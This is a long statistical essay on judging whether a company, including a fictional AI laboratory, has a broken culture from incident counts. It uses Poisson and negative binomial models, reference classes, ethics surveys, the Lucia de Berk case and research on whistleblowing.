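Dividing by size can also lead us to excuse too much. If a company with 200,000 employees has more misconduct per employee because nobody can supervise them all, its size has made it more prone to misconduct. The prosecution figures don't separate this effect from the extra opportunities for misconduct that come with more employees, so they can't show whether large companies are more prone to it.

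### Five incidents and the Poisson distribution

Once a critic has an estimate of what an ordinary company would show, she can work out what a given count is worth. The Poisson distribution gives the probability of each possible count when incidents occur independently and at a steady average rate. If the expected number is λ (the Greek letter lambda), the probability of exactly k incidents is:

P(k) = e^(−λ) × λ^k / k!

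Here e is about 2.718, and k! is k multiplied by every positive whole number below it, so 5! = 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120. λ is the expected number of incidents that outsiders would know about at an ordinary company with the same exposure, so it depends on the ordinary rate of misconduct, the exposure and the detection rate.

A company that is twice as prone has an expected number of 2λ, so for that company:

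P(k) = e^(−2λ) × (2λ)^k / k!

The likelihood ratio is this second probability divided by the ordinary company's. The k! cancels. Since (2λ)^k equals 2^k × λ^k, the λ^k also cancels and leaves 2^k. Dividing e^(−2λ) by e^(−λ) leaves e^(−λ). So:

likelihood ratio = 2^k × e^(−λ)

Each known incident doubles the ratio, while each additional incident expected of an ordinary company divides it by about 2.7. Suppose outsiders know of five incidents, which multiply the ratio by 2^5 = 32. If λ, the number expected of an ordinary company, is 4, the ratio is 32 × 0.0183 = 0.59. If λ is 1, it is 32 × 0.368 = 11.8. Someone who initially thought there was a 20% chance that the company was twice as prone to misconduct should lower that to 13% if λ is 4 and raise it to 75% if λ is 1.

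Five incidents count in the company's favour, even though an ordinary company would be expected to have only four. A company twice as prone to misconduct would be expected to have eight. The probability of exactly five incidents is 15.6% for the ordinary company and 9.2% for the one that is twice as prone.

The table gives the ratio for other counts.

| Known incidents | λ = 1 | λ = 2 | λ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
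| 0 | 0.37 | 0.14 | 0.02 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 0.54 | 0.07 |
| 5 | 11.8 | 4.3 | 0.59 |
| 8 | 94 | 35 | 4.7 |

The count starts to favour the hypothesis that the company is twice as prone to misconduct once it exceeds about 1.44λ. A company with no known incidents where one would expect four is very unlikely to be twice as prone, if the estimated detection rate is right.

The critic rarely knows λ. Suppose she thinks that 1 and 4 are equally likely. She should then average the probabilities of five incidents under each hypothesis before dividing. An ordinary company has five incidents with probability 0.3% if λ is 1 and 15.6% if λ is 4, an average of 8.0%. For a company twice as prone to incidents, the probabilities are 3.6% and 9.2%, an average of 6.4%. The ratio is 0.80, so the five incidents are slight evidence against the company being twice as prone. Averaging the two earlier ratios, 11.8 and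 0.59, would wrongly give 6.2. The incidents are mostly evidence that λ is 4, and so that such incidents are more common than she thought.

The choice of "twice as prone" is also arbitrary. For a company m times as prone, the same steps give a ratio of m^k × e^(−(m−1)λ). With five incidents and λ = 4, the best-fitting multiple is 1.25, which gives a ratio of only 1.12. With λ = 1, the best-fitting multiple is 5, which gives a ratio of 57. A critic who picks the best multiple after seeing the count will overstate her evidence, so she should choose the multiple beforehand or spread her prior over several.

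The formula also assumes that incidents are independent. If they tend to cluster, both kinds of company will have high counts more often than the formula predicts, and the ratios in the table will usually be too extreme. Even a high ratio is evidence only that a company is prone to misconduct, and that proneness may come from a bonus, as Corran's did.

### Choosing a reference class

Most disagreement about an AI company is about λ. Oriel, an imaginary laboratory, has 5,000 employees and five known incidents in three years. Critics could compare it with large companies, fast-growing start-ups or hazardous industries. The first two rows below use the average of two public violations a year at Soltes's three companies, and the figures for start-ups and hazardous industries are invented. Each row starts from a 20% probability that Oriel is twice as prone to misconduct as the companies in that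 class.

| Reference class | Expected known incidents in three years | Likelihood ratio | Belief afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large companies, with no adjustment for size | 6 | 0.08 | 2% |
| Large companies, scaled to 5,000 employees | 0.31 | 23 | 85% |
| Fast-growing start-ups | 3 | 1.6 | 28% |
| Hazardous industries | 0.5 | 19 | 83% |

Compared with large companies, the answer is either 2% or 85%, depending on whether one adjusts for headcount. Neither figure is quite right, because Oriel has far fewer employees than the companies in Soltes's sample, but its exposure is larger than its headcount suggests if millions of people use its products.

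The counts must also cover the same kinds of event. Violation Tracker doesn't record every broken promise, but a critic's list of incidents may include several. If only one of Oriel's five incidents would appear in the database, the second row should use a count of one. That lowers the ratio from 23 to 1.5 and the belief from 85% to 27%.

Start-ups, which the analyst Newman had in mind, are a natural comparison for a young company, but the evidence on them is thin. Dyck and colleagues cite a study of newly listed companies that implies 10% to 15% of them commit fraud, compared with their own estimate of 10% for large companies. They also found that securities fraud was detected less often at smaller companies, at a rate of 0.29 compared with 0.47 at larger ones. So start-ups may be slightly more prone to fraud while appearing cleaner. A laboratory that reporters follow daily will look worse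 than little-known start-ups even if it behaves the same way.

Robinson's comparison with airports and nuclear power stations sets a stricter standard. If AI can do comparable damage, the public has reason to demand comparable care. But regulators have supervised those industries for decades, so a laboratory may do worse because nobody checks it, even if its norms are ordinary. PG&E also shows that a company in a hazardous business can be careless.

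Which companies make a good comparison depends on what the critic blames. They should resemble the accused company in everything except the suspected cause. If she blames norms peculiar to OpenAI, the best comparison is with other leading laboratories, because they face much the same technology and competition. If she blames a race that affects the whole industry, she needs companies outside the race that handle similar risks. A regulator deciding whether a laboratory is safe enough needs to compare its failure rate with the rate the public should tolerate, and may not need to know whether it is worse than its rivals.

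A critic or the company's press office can always choose the class that gives the answer they want. Naming the class before counting the incidents makes this harder, and so does reporting the result for several classes, as the table does. The choice doesn't matter much if the belief stays above 80% under every defensible class, but for Oriel it affects the belief more than the incidents do.

### Surveys of poor culture

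All of these counts measure misconduct. A critic's prior should be based on the share of companies whose culture is broken, which nobody seems to have measured. Surveys measure several things that are easily mistaken for that share, and their results differ widely.

Graham, Grennan and colleagues (2022) surveyed 1,348 North American executives for *Corporate culture*, and 84% said their company needed to improve its culture. That doesn't mean 84% of companies have a broken culture, because an executive might only want people to take more initiative or hold fewer meetings.

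The Global Business Ethics Survey measures the strength of ethical culture. In 2023 it covered more than 70,000 employees in 42 countries, and only 13% worked in what the organisers classed as a strong ethical culture, according to Jaclyn Jaeger's account of the findings. The organisers didn't ask employees directly whether their culture was strong, but calculated a score from questions about, for example, how committed managers were to ethics and whether the organisation held people accountable. The other 87% worked in cultures that could have been anything from decent to rotten.

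In 2023, 56% of American employees surveyed viewed their organisation's culture positively, the lowest share in ten years, according to the Ethics & Compliance Initiative's *ECI Announces Publication of the Global Business Ethics Survey® U.S. Trends Report* (2025). The Initiative's survey also found that employees who saw their ethical culture as weak were four times as likely to feel pressure to compromise standards as those who saw it as strong.

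That ratio of four may be a poor estimate of the likelihood ratio because the same people rated the culture and reported the pressure. Someone angry with a manager may rate the culture poorly and also report pressure. The ratio also leaves out people who rated their culture between weak and strong, and including them would probably lower it.

The share of employees who say they have noticed misconduct depends heavily on who asks and how. The global survey found that 65% had observed misconduct in the previous 12 months. In a survey of 12,000 employees in 16 countries by the Institute of Business Ethics and the Compliance Institute, 25% had been aware of misconduct or illegal activity in the previous year, according to The Star's *Ethical misconduct at work is not always reported* (2024). The countries and questions differ, but the gap is too wide for either survey to supply a precise base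 rate. For American employees in 2023, Jaeger gives 53% and the Ethics & Compliance Initiative's later report gives 46%.

The surveys are a little more useful for measuring silence, since a culture that stops people from reporting misconduct is broken by definition. In the American figures for 2023, 46% of employees had observed misconduct and 64% of those had reported it, so about 17% of all employees had seen misconduct and kept quiet. Of those who reported it, 49% said they suffered retaliation, or about another 14% of all employees. Together, about 31% had the kind of experience that a broken culture would produce.

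The surveys count employees rather than companies, so they don't show what share of companies have broken cultures. A few very large employers could account for much of the total. The surveys could overstate the problem, because one person's silence doesn't establish a norm and some managers probably had other reasons for decisions that felt like retaliation. They could also understate it, because people in a thoroughly broken culture may no longer recognise misconduct.

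For an ordinary company, a prior of between 10% and 30% that the culture is broken is only a reasonable guess, and where a critic starts in that range makes a considerable difference. The falsified test log at Corran, with a likelihood ratio of 10, raises a 10% prior to 53% and a 30% prior to 81%. The ignored safety commitment, with a ratio of 2, raises the same priors to 18% and 46%.

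## When several incidents are several pieces of evidence

A critic thinks there is a 20% chance that Corran's culture is broken, then hears of five incidents there. She has to decide how many times to update. Suppose each incident, taken alone, is twice as likely in a broken culture as in a sound one. Her prior odds are 1 to 4. If she updates once for each incident, she doubles those odds five times and gets 8 to 1, or a probability of 89%.

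Suppose these are the five incidents:

- Corran released a scheduling product without the outside security review that it had promised hospitals.
- Thieves took patient records through a hole in that product which the review would have caught.
- Corran broke a promise to give hospitals 60 days' notice of new products.
- A sales manager in another region bribed a hospital's buyer.
- Payroll managers withheld overtime pay from night staff.

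Corran's chief executive had brought the release forward by three months, which left no time for the review or the notice. The missing review, the theft and the short notice all follow from that one decision. If the critic counts them as one piece of evidence, she doubles her odds three times instead of five and gets 2 to 1, a probability of 67%.

### Conditional independence

Two incidents are conditionally independent if, for someone who already knew whether the culture was broken, learning of one would tell her nothing about the other. Write B for "the culture is broken" and E₁ and E₂ for the two incidents. Then:

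P(E₁ and E₂ given B) = P(E₁ given B) × P(E₂ given B)

The same must hold with "not B" in place of B. If both equations hold, the critic can multiply the two likelihood ratios. If they don't, the ratio for the second incident has to take the first as known:

ratio for E₂ = P(E₂ given E₁ and B) / P(E₂ given E₁ and not B)

Once Corran has skipped the review, thieves are about as likely to find the hole whatever the staff's norms are. The likelihood ratio for the theft is therefore about 1, so the theft adds almost no further evidence about the culture.

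Some links between incidents don't cause double counting. If culture affects misconduct, a bribe at Corran is evidence of a broken culture and therefore of other misconduct there, and the multiplication already allows for that. Double counting comes from links that would remain even if the critic knew the state of the culture.

Even entirely separate decisions can be linked in this way, because companies that aren't broken differ from one another. Suppose a broken company lapses on 60% of the occasions when it could. Of the other companies, a quarter are under heavy pressure from a competitor and also lapse 60% of the time, while the rest lapse 20% of the time. The other companies lapse 30% of the time on average, so a single lapse is still twice as likely at a broken company. But five lapses on five occasions have a probability of 7.8% at a broken company and 2.0% at the others, which gives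 a ratio of about 4 instead of the 32 we would get by treating the lapses as independent. The critic's belief that the company is broken should therefore be 50%, not 89%. However many lapses she hears of, the ratio will never exceed 4, because a quarter of the companies that aren't broken lapse as often as the broken ones.

### Tracing stories back to decisions

A critic can reduce double counting by working through her list before she calculates anything.

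1. **Rewrite each story as a decision.** Instead of "thieves took patient records", she should write down who chose what, and when.
2. **Ask what would have happened otherwise.** If a later event would not have occurred had the earlier decision gone the other way, and nobody made a fresh choice in between, she should merge the two. Had Corran's managers told hospitals after the theft that the review had taken place, the lie would have been a new decision and deserved its own ratio.
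3. **Name the people who decided.** Five bad decisions by one executive are strong evidence about her and weaker evidence about norms that thousands of others share. The bribe and the unpaid overtime are more useful here, because the culprits worked in different departments and may never have met.
4. **Follow each account to whoever first knew of it.** Ten articles may rest on one leaked memo, and a lawsuit may cite an article whose only source was the plaintiff.

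Suppose three otherwise separate stories, each with a ratio of 2, come from one former employee who is 70% likely to be telling the truth. If she is, the critic's belief should be 67%, and if she invented them it should stay at 20%, so the weighted average is 53%. Even if she told a hundred such stories, the critic's belief could not pass 76% while her credibility stayed at 70%. It could go higher if a second source who had never spoken to her came forward.

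Outsiders will often get stuck, usually at the second step, because they can't tell whether three lapses came from one meeting or three. In that case the critic can calculate both ways and report the range, which is 67% to 89% for Corran's five incidents.

### Weak incidents that resemble one another

A link between incidents can also make them stronger evidence. Suppose five departments at Corran each lose one internal message about a fault. People lose messages everywhere, so each loss has a likelihood ratio of perhaps 1.1, and all five together raise a 20% belief in a broken culture only to 29%.

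Now suppose that each of the five lost messages would have shown when a manager first learned of the fault. If staff lose messages by accident, perhaps one lost message in five is of this kind, and all five would be only 1 time in 3,125. If staff have learned to delete anything that shows when a manager knew, perhaps four in five are, and all five would be 33% of the time. The resemblance is therefore about 1,000 times as likely under a shared norm as under separate accidents, though no single loss would have drawn attention.

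The resemblance is evidence of a common cause, but that cause need not be a norm. Corran's backdated contracts were also alike, since every one came from a manager just short of a target, and that was a clue to the bonus. A program that deletes messages with a certain label after 30 days might explain the lost messages.

The critic also noticed the resemblance after reading the stories. She might have been equally impressed by any of 50 resemblances as unlikely as this one, in features such as the month, the product, the department or the culprit's rank. The chance that accidents alone would produce at least one of them is up to 1.6%, which lowers the ratio from 1,000 to about 20. That is still strong evidence, but the larger figure would be easier to justify if she had predicted the resemblance from the first two incidents and then found it in the other three.

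### When separate accounts agree

Witnesses' accounts can support one another in a similar way. Suppose three former employees who have never met each say that Corran launches products on unfinished tests. None is very reliable, but by the argument from coherence, their agreement makes the story credible, because people who invent things independently rarely invent the same thing. If each had picked one of 20 possible complaints at random, the chance that all three matched would be 1 in 400.

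The argument fails if the witnesses have talked to each other or read the same article. It is also weak if their story is an obvious one to invent. If half of all resentful former employees would invent the claim that greedy managers ignored warnings, three of them would all make that claim one time in eight even if it were false.

The philosophers Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann proved in *Bayesian Epistemology* (2003) that no ranking of sets of claims by how well they fit together can guarantee that the better-fitting set is more probable, other things being equal, because the order can depend on how reliable the witnesses are. The invented figures below illustrate this. Each company faces three claims, each with its own independent witness, and the prior probability that all three are true is 10%.

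| | Claims about Corran | Claims about a competitor |
|---|---|---|
| Prior: all three true | 10% | 10% |
| Prior: exactly two true | 30% | 20% |
| Prior: exactly one true | 0% | 60% |
| Prior: none true | 60% | 10% |
| Belief in all three, if each witness is 10 times as likely to assert a true claim as a false one | 77% | 79% |
| Belief in all three, if each witness is only twice as likely to | 31% | 28% |

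The claims about the competitor are more credible than those about Corran if the witnesses are reliable, and less credible if they aren't. So a critic has to estimate how reliable each witness is and how probable the whole story was before anyone told it, rather than rely on how neatly the accounts fit together.

### Looking at eight companies at once

Critics usually notice a company because its record is striking, rather than choosing the company first and then examining its record. Suppose eight companies in a trade all have sound cultures, and each has an independent 10% chance of showing a striking cluster of incidents by luck. The probability that at least one does is 1 − 0.9⁸, or 57%. A critic who points to that company can truthfully say that luck would produce such a record only one time in ten, but she would more likely than not have had some company to point to, even though all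 eight cultures are sound.

This search effect is easy to underestimate. *Healthcare serial killer or coincidence?* (Green, Gill and colleagues, 2022), a report for the Royal Statistical Society's forensic section, gives a simple example. If 1,000 events fall at random across a year, the chance that some day will have eight or more is over 93%, although the chance for any particular day is below 1%.

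The cluster is still evidence of a broken culture, however many companies the critic looked at. If 40% of companies with broken cultures would show such a cluster, compared with 10% of sound ones, the likelihood ratio is 4, and seeing the cluster raises a 20% belief that the culture is broken to 50%. The critic would be mistaken to treat the 10% as the probability that the company is sound, which would put the chance of a broken culture at 90%.

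She also goes wrong if she is vague about what she is looking for. Suppose she would have been equally impressed by a cluster of privacy lapses, broken promises, accidents, lawsuits or angry resignations, and each has a 10% chance of occurring by luck at each company. The probability of at least one such cluster among the eight sound companies is then 1 − 0.9⁴⁰, or 98.5%. She could guard against this by deciding beforehand what will count and publishing the records of all eight companies, including the unremarkable ones.

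### The case of Lucia de Berk

Statisticians have studied these errors most closely in trials of nurses. Colleagues of Lucia de Berk, a Dutch paediatric nurse, had gossiped for months about her hard childhood and striking personality when a child in her care died suddenly. The hospital immediately declared the death unexpected. Officials then classed eight more deaths or resuscitations during her shifts as suspicious, and investigators linked her to further cases at two other hospitals where she had worked. A court convicted her of murder in 2003 and sentenced her to life in prison. After an appeal in 2004, she stood convicted of seven murders and three attempted murders.

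At the original trial, a criminologist testified that the probability of so many deaths during her shifts was 1 in 342 million. For each of three hospitals, he had calculated a p-value, which is the probability of at least that many incidents if she were no more dangerous than other nurses. He then multiplied the three p-values. Multiplying is valid for likelihood ratios when the evidence is conditionally independent, but not for p-values. A nurse with an average record would have a p-value of about 0.5 at each hospital, so if she worked at 20 hospitals, this method would make her record look like a one-in-a-million event.

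The calculation also assumed that every nurse was equally likely to experience an incident on any shift, as Meester, Collins and colleagues explain in *On the (ab)use of statistics in the legal case* (2008). In *Elementary Statistics on Trial (the case of Lucia de Berk)* (2010), Gill, Groeneboom and de Jong let that likelihood vary between nurses and got a probability of 1 in 49 from the same data. Green and colleagues say it may have been as high as 1 in 25.

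Some nurses can have more deaths on their shifts than others for innocent reasons. In one hospital's records, most deaths occurred in the morning, when more nurses were on duty and full-time staff worked many of their hours. A conscientious nurse also checks her patients more often, so she discovers deaths that a lazier colleague would leave for the next shift. De Berk was by all accounts a good nurse, and she was promoted to harder tasks at about the time managers began moving babies with genetic defects from intensive care to wards like hers.

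The count was open to bias, because someone had to decide which deaths were suspicious. People who already suspect a nurse are more likely to put a doubtful death on her list, and the longer list then seems to confirm their suspicion. A court acquitted de Berk in 2010, after new medical evidence had also emerged.

### Which lessons apply to companies

Green and colleagues think clusters have some value. Harold Shipman, an English doctor, killed at least 15 patients, and other doctors had noticed that his patients died unusually often. The police found too little to charge him until they learned that someone had altered patients' wills in his favour. Investigators then found that he had falsified medical records. People who notice a cluster should look for evidence of a different kind. At a company this might be a memo, or testimony that managers punished an employee who objected. If investigators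 search and find no such evidence, and they probably would have found it had it existed, the critic should lower her estimate of how likely it is that the culture is broken.

The report's advice on blinding also applies. In one experiment, forensic pathologists were more likely to call a child's death a homicide if the case notes described a black child in the care of the mother's boyfriend than if they described a white child in the care of a grandmother. Green and colleagues therefore want experts to judge each death without knowing whether the suspect was on duty. A critic could have somebody remove the company names from a set of incidents at Corran and its competitors, then ask a third person to sort them into misconduct, honest error and bad luck. Otherwise, if Corran and a competitor each have ten ambiguous incidents, and a reviewer counts half of them against Corran but only a fifth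 against the competitor, Corran will look two and a half times as bad even though the two records are the same.

Investigators must also consider causes that nobody involved has thought of. In Toronto, people suspected a nurse of causing a cluster of deaths on a neonatal ward, and only later discovered that new latex parts in feeding tubes and bottles could have been responsible. The accused may not know the cause either. De Berk's judges asked whether she could explain the deaths, and she could not. The report recommends expert panels independent of both the suspect and the institution, because hospital managers may have a motive to blame a bad employee instead of their own staffing decisions. Company executives can have the same motive.

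But that motive makes the analogy with critics imperfect. In the nurses' cases, investigators blamed a person and overlooked the institution. Someone who blames a company's culture is prone to the opposite mistake of overlooking a single dishonest manager.

The biggest difference between the nurse cases and a company's culture is the prior. Very few of the world's many millions of health workers have murdered patients, so Green and colleagues put the prior odds that any one nurse is a murderer at about one in millions. Even if a cluster is a million times more probable when the nurse is a murderer, coincidence may still be the better explanation. The prior for a broken culture is more like 10% to 30%, so critics of companies need much less evidence than prosecutors of nurses, especially since they usually aren't trying to send anyone to prison.

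It is also often unclear in the hospital cases whether anyone committed a crime. By contrast, a company has often admitted the incidents on a critic's list, or a court has established them, and the dispute is over what they have in common. Hospitals keep registers, however, so a statistician can compare a ward's deaths with and without a particular nurse on duty, whereas nobody can observe Corran without its norms.

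### Greenwood and Yule's munitions workers

The probability of de Berk's record changed from one in hundreds of millions to 1 in 49 largely because the statisticians allowed for differences between nurses. Greenwood and Yule (1920) had worked out how to do this 90 years earlier in *An Inquiry into the Nature of Frequency Distributions Representative of Multiple Happenings*, using accidents in munitions factories. In one of their examples, 647 women making shells had 301 accidents in five weeks. If every woman had run the same risk and accidents had happened at random, the number of accidents per woman would have followed a Poisson distribution.

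| Accidents per woman | Women observed | Poisson | Negative binomial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 447 | 406 | 442 |
| 1 | 132 | 189 | 140 |
| 2 | 42 | 45 | 45 |
| 3 | 21 | 7 | 14 |
| 4 | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| 5 or more | 2 | 0.1 | 2 |

More women than expected had no accidents, and 26 had three or more, compared with about 8 under the Poisson distribution. To explain this, Greenwood and Yule supposed that each woman had her own steady accident rate, and that these rates varied between women along a gamma curve. This is a family of skewed curves over the positive numbers, and they chose it for mathematical convenience. Averaging the Poisson formula over all the women's rates gives the negative binomial distribution:

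P(k) = [Γ(r + k) / (Γ(r) × k!)] × (c / (c + 1))^r × (1 / (c + 1))^k

Here k is the number of accidents, r and c are the constants that shape the gamma curve, and Γ extends the factorial to fractions, with Γ(n) = (n − 1)! for a whole number n. The mean is r/c. The variance, a measure of how widely the counts spread, is the mean plus mean²/r, while in a Poisson distribution it equals the mean. The shell workers' mean was 0.47 and their variance 0.69, which gives r ≈ 0.96 and c ≈ 2.06.

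This matters to a critic because ordinary companies presumably differ in how prone they are to incidents too. In the earlier Poisson example, where an ordinary company averaged one incident, five incidents were 11.8 times as likely at a company twice as prone, which raised a 20% belief that the company was the more prone kind to 75%. If companies of each kind vary about as much as the shell workers did (r = 1), the probability of five incidents is 1.6% at an ordinary company and 4.4% at one of the kind that is twice as prone on average. The ratio is then only 2.8, and the belief rises to 41%.

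### Prone from the start, or prone after the first lapse

Greenwood and Yule considered another explanation, in which all the women began with the same risk but having an accident changed a woman's later risk, perhaps by shaking her confidence. They thought both processes probably operated in reality. In a simple version of the second process, every woman starts with a rate of 0.38 accidents per five weeks, and each accident she has adds 0.40 to her rate. After five weeks, the number of accidents per woman follows the same negative binomial distribution with the same constants. In general, a starting rate a that rises by b with each accident gives, after a time t, r = a/b and c/(c + 1) = e^(−bt). So the excellent fit in the table can't show whether the women differed to begin with.

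The same problem arises with companies. One company may have been prone to misconduct from the start because its founders hired people who thought deadlines mattered more than promises. Another may have begun with sound norms, until somebody broke a promise, nothing happened, and colleagues concluded that the rule was not serious. Sociologists call this gradual slide the normalisation of deviance. Nobody could tell from incident counts alone, even for a thousand companies, how many were of each type.

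The dates of the incidents help only a little. They should be spread fairly evenly over the years if the company's rate of misconduct is steady, and bunched in later years if each lapse makes the next easier. But a fast-growing company will also have more incidents in later years, because its exposure grows. And if the effect of old lapses fades so that the company's rate after k incidents in t years is (r + k)/(c + t), where r and c are constants, every possible sequence of dates is exactly as probable as it would be if companies had steady rates that differed from the start.

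The distinction hardly matters for predicting further trouble. In both versions of the shell factory, a woman who has had three accidents has about four times the expected rate of a woman who has had none. The distinction matters more for deciding what to do. If a company's first lapse made the others easier, punishing it might have prevented them, even though the first lapse may have been bad luck. If the company was prone to misconduct from the start, punishing one lapse would have left the cause in place. Both companies may now have a broken culture, and the total number of incidents doesn't show which history a company had.

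In *Contributions to the Theory of Accident Proneness*, Bates and Neyman (1952) asked whether minor accidents could predict severe ones. They were interested in choosing people for jobs such as flying, where a person's first severe accident is often fatal. They assumed that each person's expected number of minor accidents was a fixed multiple of their expected number of severe ones. On that assumption, the total number of minor accidents holds all the useful information, so there is no need to give some kinds more weight than others. They had no data to test the assumption directly, though it did well on similar problems.

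Critics make the same assumption when they treat a company's small lapses as a sign that it will commit serious ones. The assumption is plausible if the same people make both kinds of decision, as when executives who break minor promises about testing also decide whether to release a dangerous model. But the fact that Corran's payroll managers withheld overtime pay is poor evidence about whether its engineers would hide a fault in a hospital's records.

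## How incidents become public and how that distorts the picture

Greenwood and Yule had an accident count for every woman in the factory, whereas a critic of a company knows only about the incidents that happened to reach her. How much she can learn about each one depends partly on how it reached her.

Suppose an update to Corran's software sometimes shows one patient's allergies in another patient's record. A tester found the fault beforehand, but his team leader released it anyway because a large customer was waiting. The public could learn about this in four ways.

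### Four routes to publicity

Corran could disclose the fault. A company usually knows better than anyone how far a fault spread, so Corran's notice might be the only place to learn that 40 hospitals had the faulty version for six hours. The notice probably wouldn't mention the tester.

A tester could send a reporter the message in which his team leader overruled him about a release. Readers would then learn that a culpable decision lay behind the software fault, which makes it misconduct. They wouldn't learn whether the same team leader had held back ten earlier releases, because the tester has no reason to send those messages.

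An incident can become public when a victim complains. If a patient reacts badly to a drug and the hospital traces the mistake to an incorrect record, the harm becomes public even if everyone at Corran keeps quiet. But this only happens when someone notices an injury and can trace it, so reckless decisions that happened to hurt nobody don't come out this way.

A court or regulator could expose an incident. Lawyers can obtain internal messages and question team leaders under oath, so legal proceedings give the best evidence about who knew what. But they are slow and cover only the subject of the claim, and a settlement can end them before anyone publishes the documents.

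### Who uncovers corporate fraud

Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, traced how 216 alleged frauds came out at American companies with assets above $750 million between 1996 and 2004. They read about 800 news articles on each case to find who started the exposure. Often it was not the person the press called the whistleblower. For Enron they credit the Texas edition of *The Wall Street Journal*, not Sherron Watkins, the employee who became famous as the whistleblower.

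Companies exposed the fraud themselves in about 30% of the cases, and the other 152 cases came out in other ways. Most of the companies' own disclosures followed a change of management or a financial crisis. A new chief executive has good reason to disclose her predecessor's lapses, so a run of disclosures in her first year is little evidence that conduct has got worse.

| Who set the exposure in motion | Share of the 152 cases |
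|---|---|
| Employees | 17% |
| Short sellers | 14.5% |
| Financial analysts | about 14% |
| Journalists | 13% |
| Industry regulators | 13% |
| Auditors | 10.5% |
| The SEC | 7% |
| Plaintiffs' lawyers | 3% |
| Shareholders | 3% |
| Others | about 5% |

Regulators and plaintiffs' lawyers began only 23% of these exposures, so lawsuits more often add detail to a scandal than start one.

Employees know the most about misconduct and suffer the most for speaking out. Of those who gave their names, 82% said they had lost their jobs, left under pressure or had their duties changed significantly. Money seems to encourage employees to come forward. American law gives people who expose fraud against the government 15% to 30% of the money recovered, which matters most in health care, where the government pays many of the bills. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds there and 14% elsewhere. Neither more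 frivolous suits nor flatter hierarchies in health care explained the gap.

Few people who reveal that an AI company broke a safety promise could expect such a reward. Short sellers, analysts and shareholders exposed almost a third of the 152 cases, but they have little reason to study a company whose shares don't trade publicly. The same economists later estimated a detection rate of one third, using large American companies that nearly all had such people watching them. That rate may be too high for a privately held laboratory, unless its fame attracts enough scrutiny from others to compensate.

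### Whether staff can report inside the company

A leak can be a sign that internal reporting failed. IZA World of Labor, a research summary service, lists fewer reports to authorities and the media among the benefits of encouraging staff to report internally. If that is right, some people go to the press because nobody inside would listen.

*The Difficulty of Being Good* (Soltes, 2018) tested corporate integrity hotlines by sending four anonymous inquiries to each of 250 companies, drawn at random from 685 large and mid-sized American ones. According to ProMarket, a University of Chicago publication, the inquiries concerned a city councillor who wanted to use the company's car park for a school event, a supervisor who suggested holding back invoices to protect the quarter's budget, a colleague photographed at a white-supremacist rally, and an employee whose supervisor penalised him for not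 drinking with clients.

A fifth of the companies had some obstacle to reporting, such as a disconnected phone line. One "anonymous" hotline accepted only e-mails from company accounts. Thirteen percent of the companies, possibly including some of the same ones, discouraged anonymity in their written codes. That share was 17% among companies with three recent regulatory violations and 10% among those with one.

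More than 90% of companies nevertheless answered within two weeks, which is evidence that hotlines are not mostly for show. But Soltes could observe only the replies, not whether companies investigated. He quotes an audit manager at the security company ADT, who wrote that before 2014 nobody there adequately investigated the hundred or more fraud allegations its hotline received each year. At least seven calls over two years had pointed to one scheme, which cost the company more than $100,000. Acting on the first call might have kept the loss to $7,000.

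A hotline is one of the few parts of a safety culture that an outsider can test, by calling it. But a hotline that doesn't work is weak evidence of a broken culture. Obstacles to using hotlines were more common at companies that a statistical model rated as less likely to have weak financial controls, perhaps because fewer people there needed the hotline and nobody noticed the fault.

Leakers and hotline callers often pass on what a colleague told them, which outsiders tend to dismiss as gossip. Stubben, Burris and colleagues, in *Not just hearsay and rumor*, analysed more than two million internal reports and found that managers judged second-hand accounts credible more often than first-hand ones. Managers can check a story against the files, which outsiders usually can't do, so the finding is a reason to look into a second-hand leak but not to believe it straight away.

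### Why a better culture can report more

In the 1990s the organisational researcher Amy Edmondson found that well-led hospital units had more drug errors on record, though she had expected them to have fewer. Psych Safety's *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* summarises her 1996 paper, which studied eight units in two teaching hospitals. For six months, investigators read patients' charts, visited the units daily and collected confidential reports. They detected between 2.3 and 23.7 errors per 1,000 patient-days, depending on the unit. Separately, 159 nurses, physicians and pharmacists rated how their units worked.

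Units that rated their nurse manager's coaching more highly had more detected errors, with a rank correlation of 0.74 (1 would be an exact match). Sicker patients didn't explain the pattern, which became slightly stronger when Edmondson adjusted for severity of illness. She concluded that staff in the open units were more willing to report errors. A second researcher, who hadn't seen the error counts or the survey, ranked the units by how openly people discussed mistakes, and his ranking was close to the ranking by errors. In the most authoritarian unit, a nurse who had hurt a patient said the manager made her feel "on trial".

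Edmondson found a correlation of 0.79 between coaching and errors known only from voluntary reports, but 0.31 for errors that also turned up in the charts. With only eight units, the 0.31 could easily be chance. The gap between the two correlations is roughly what we would expect if openness affected reporting much more than it affected the errors themselves. She acknowledged that she couldn't separate actual errors from detected ones, so her data don't show that the open units were safer.

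Reported incidents can be a tiny fraction of the total. *Use of Chart and Record Reviews to Detect Medication Errors* cites a study at a Boston hospital in which independent reviewers found 1,000 errors for every one that staff had reported. If one ward reports one error in 1,000 and another reports three, the second will look three times as dangerous even if both make the same number of errors.

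A high count of reported incidents isn't generally a good sign, though. The review *Nurses' safety attitudes and their impact on patient outcomes in acute‐care hospitals* covers six studies of medication errors, and four of them linked better safety attitudes with fewer errors. In some of these, nurses reported both their attitudes and the errors, which may have made the link look stronger. Still, better attitudes should prevent some errors and lead people to report others, and which effect is larger will vary.

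Edmondson's result also doesn't apply well to a whole company. In Harvard Magazine's *Secret Errors Kill*, she said it wasn't "an 'organizational culture' effect" but a feature of groups of about four to 20 people. If one open team at a laboratory files 70 of its 80 reports, nothing can be inferred from the total about the teams where people are afraid to report problems.

In *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, Stubben and Welch (2020) analysed nearly two million reports that staff and others made to more than 1,000 listed American companies through NAVEX's hotlines. Companies with more internal reports later had fewer and smaller government fines and major lawsuits.

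*Internal Whistleblowing's Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018), their summary of an earlier draft, reports that companies whose hotline use was one standard deviation above average, a typical amount of variation between companies, had 6.9% fewer pending lawsuits over the next three years and paid 20.4% less in settlements.

Managers may have used the reports to fix problems early, or careful managers may both advertise the hotline and avoid lawsuits for other reasons. We can't tell which from a correlation. A 6.9% difference is also too small to distinguish one company from another. More than half of the reports concerned personnel matters such as harassment, so they may have little bearing on whether engineers report a dangerous model. Still, the study undermines the assumption that more reports mean more wrongdoing.

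### Uneven scrutiny

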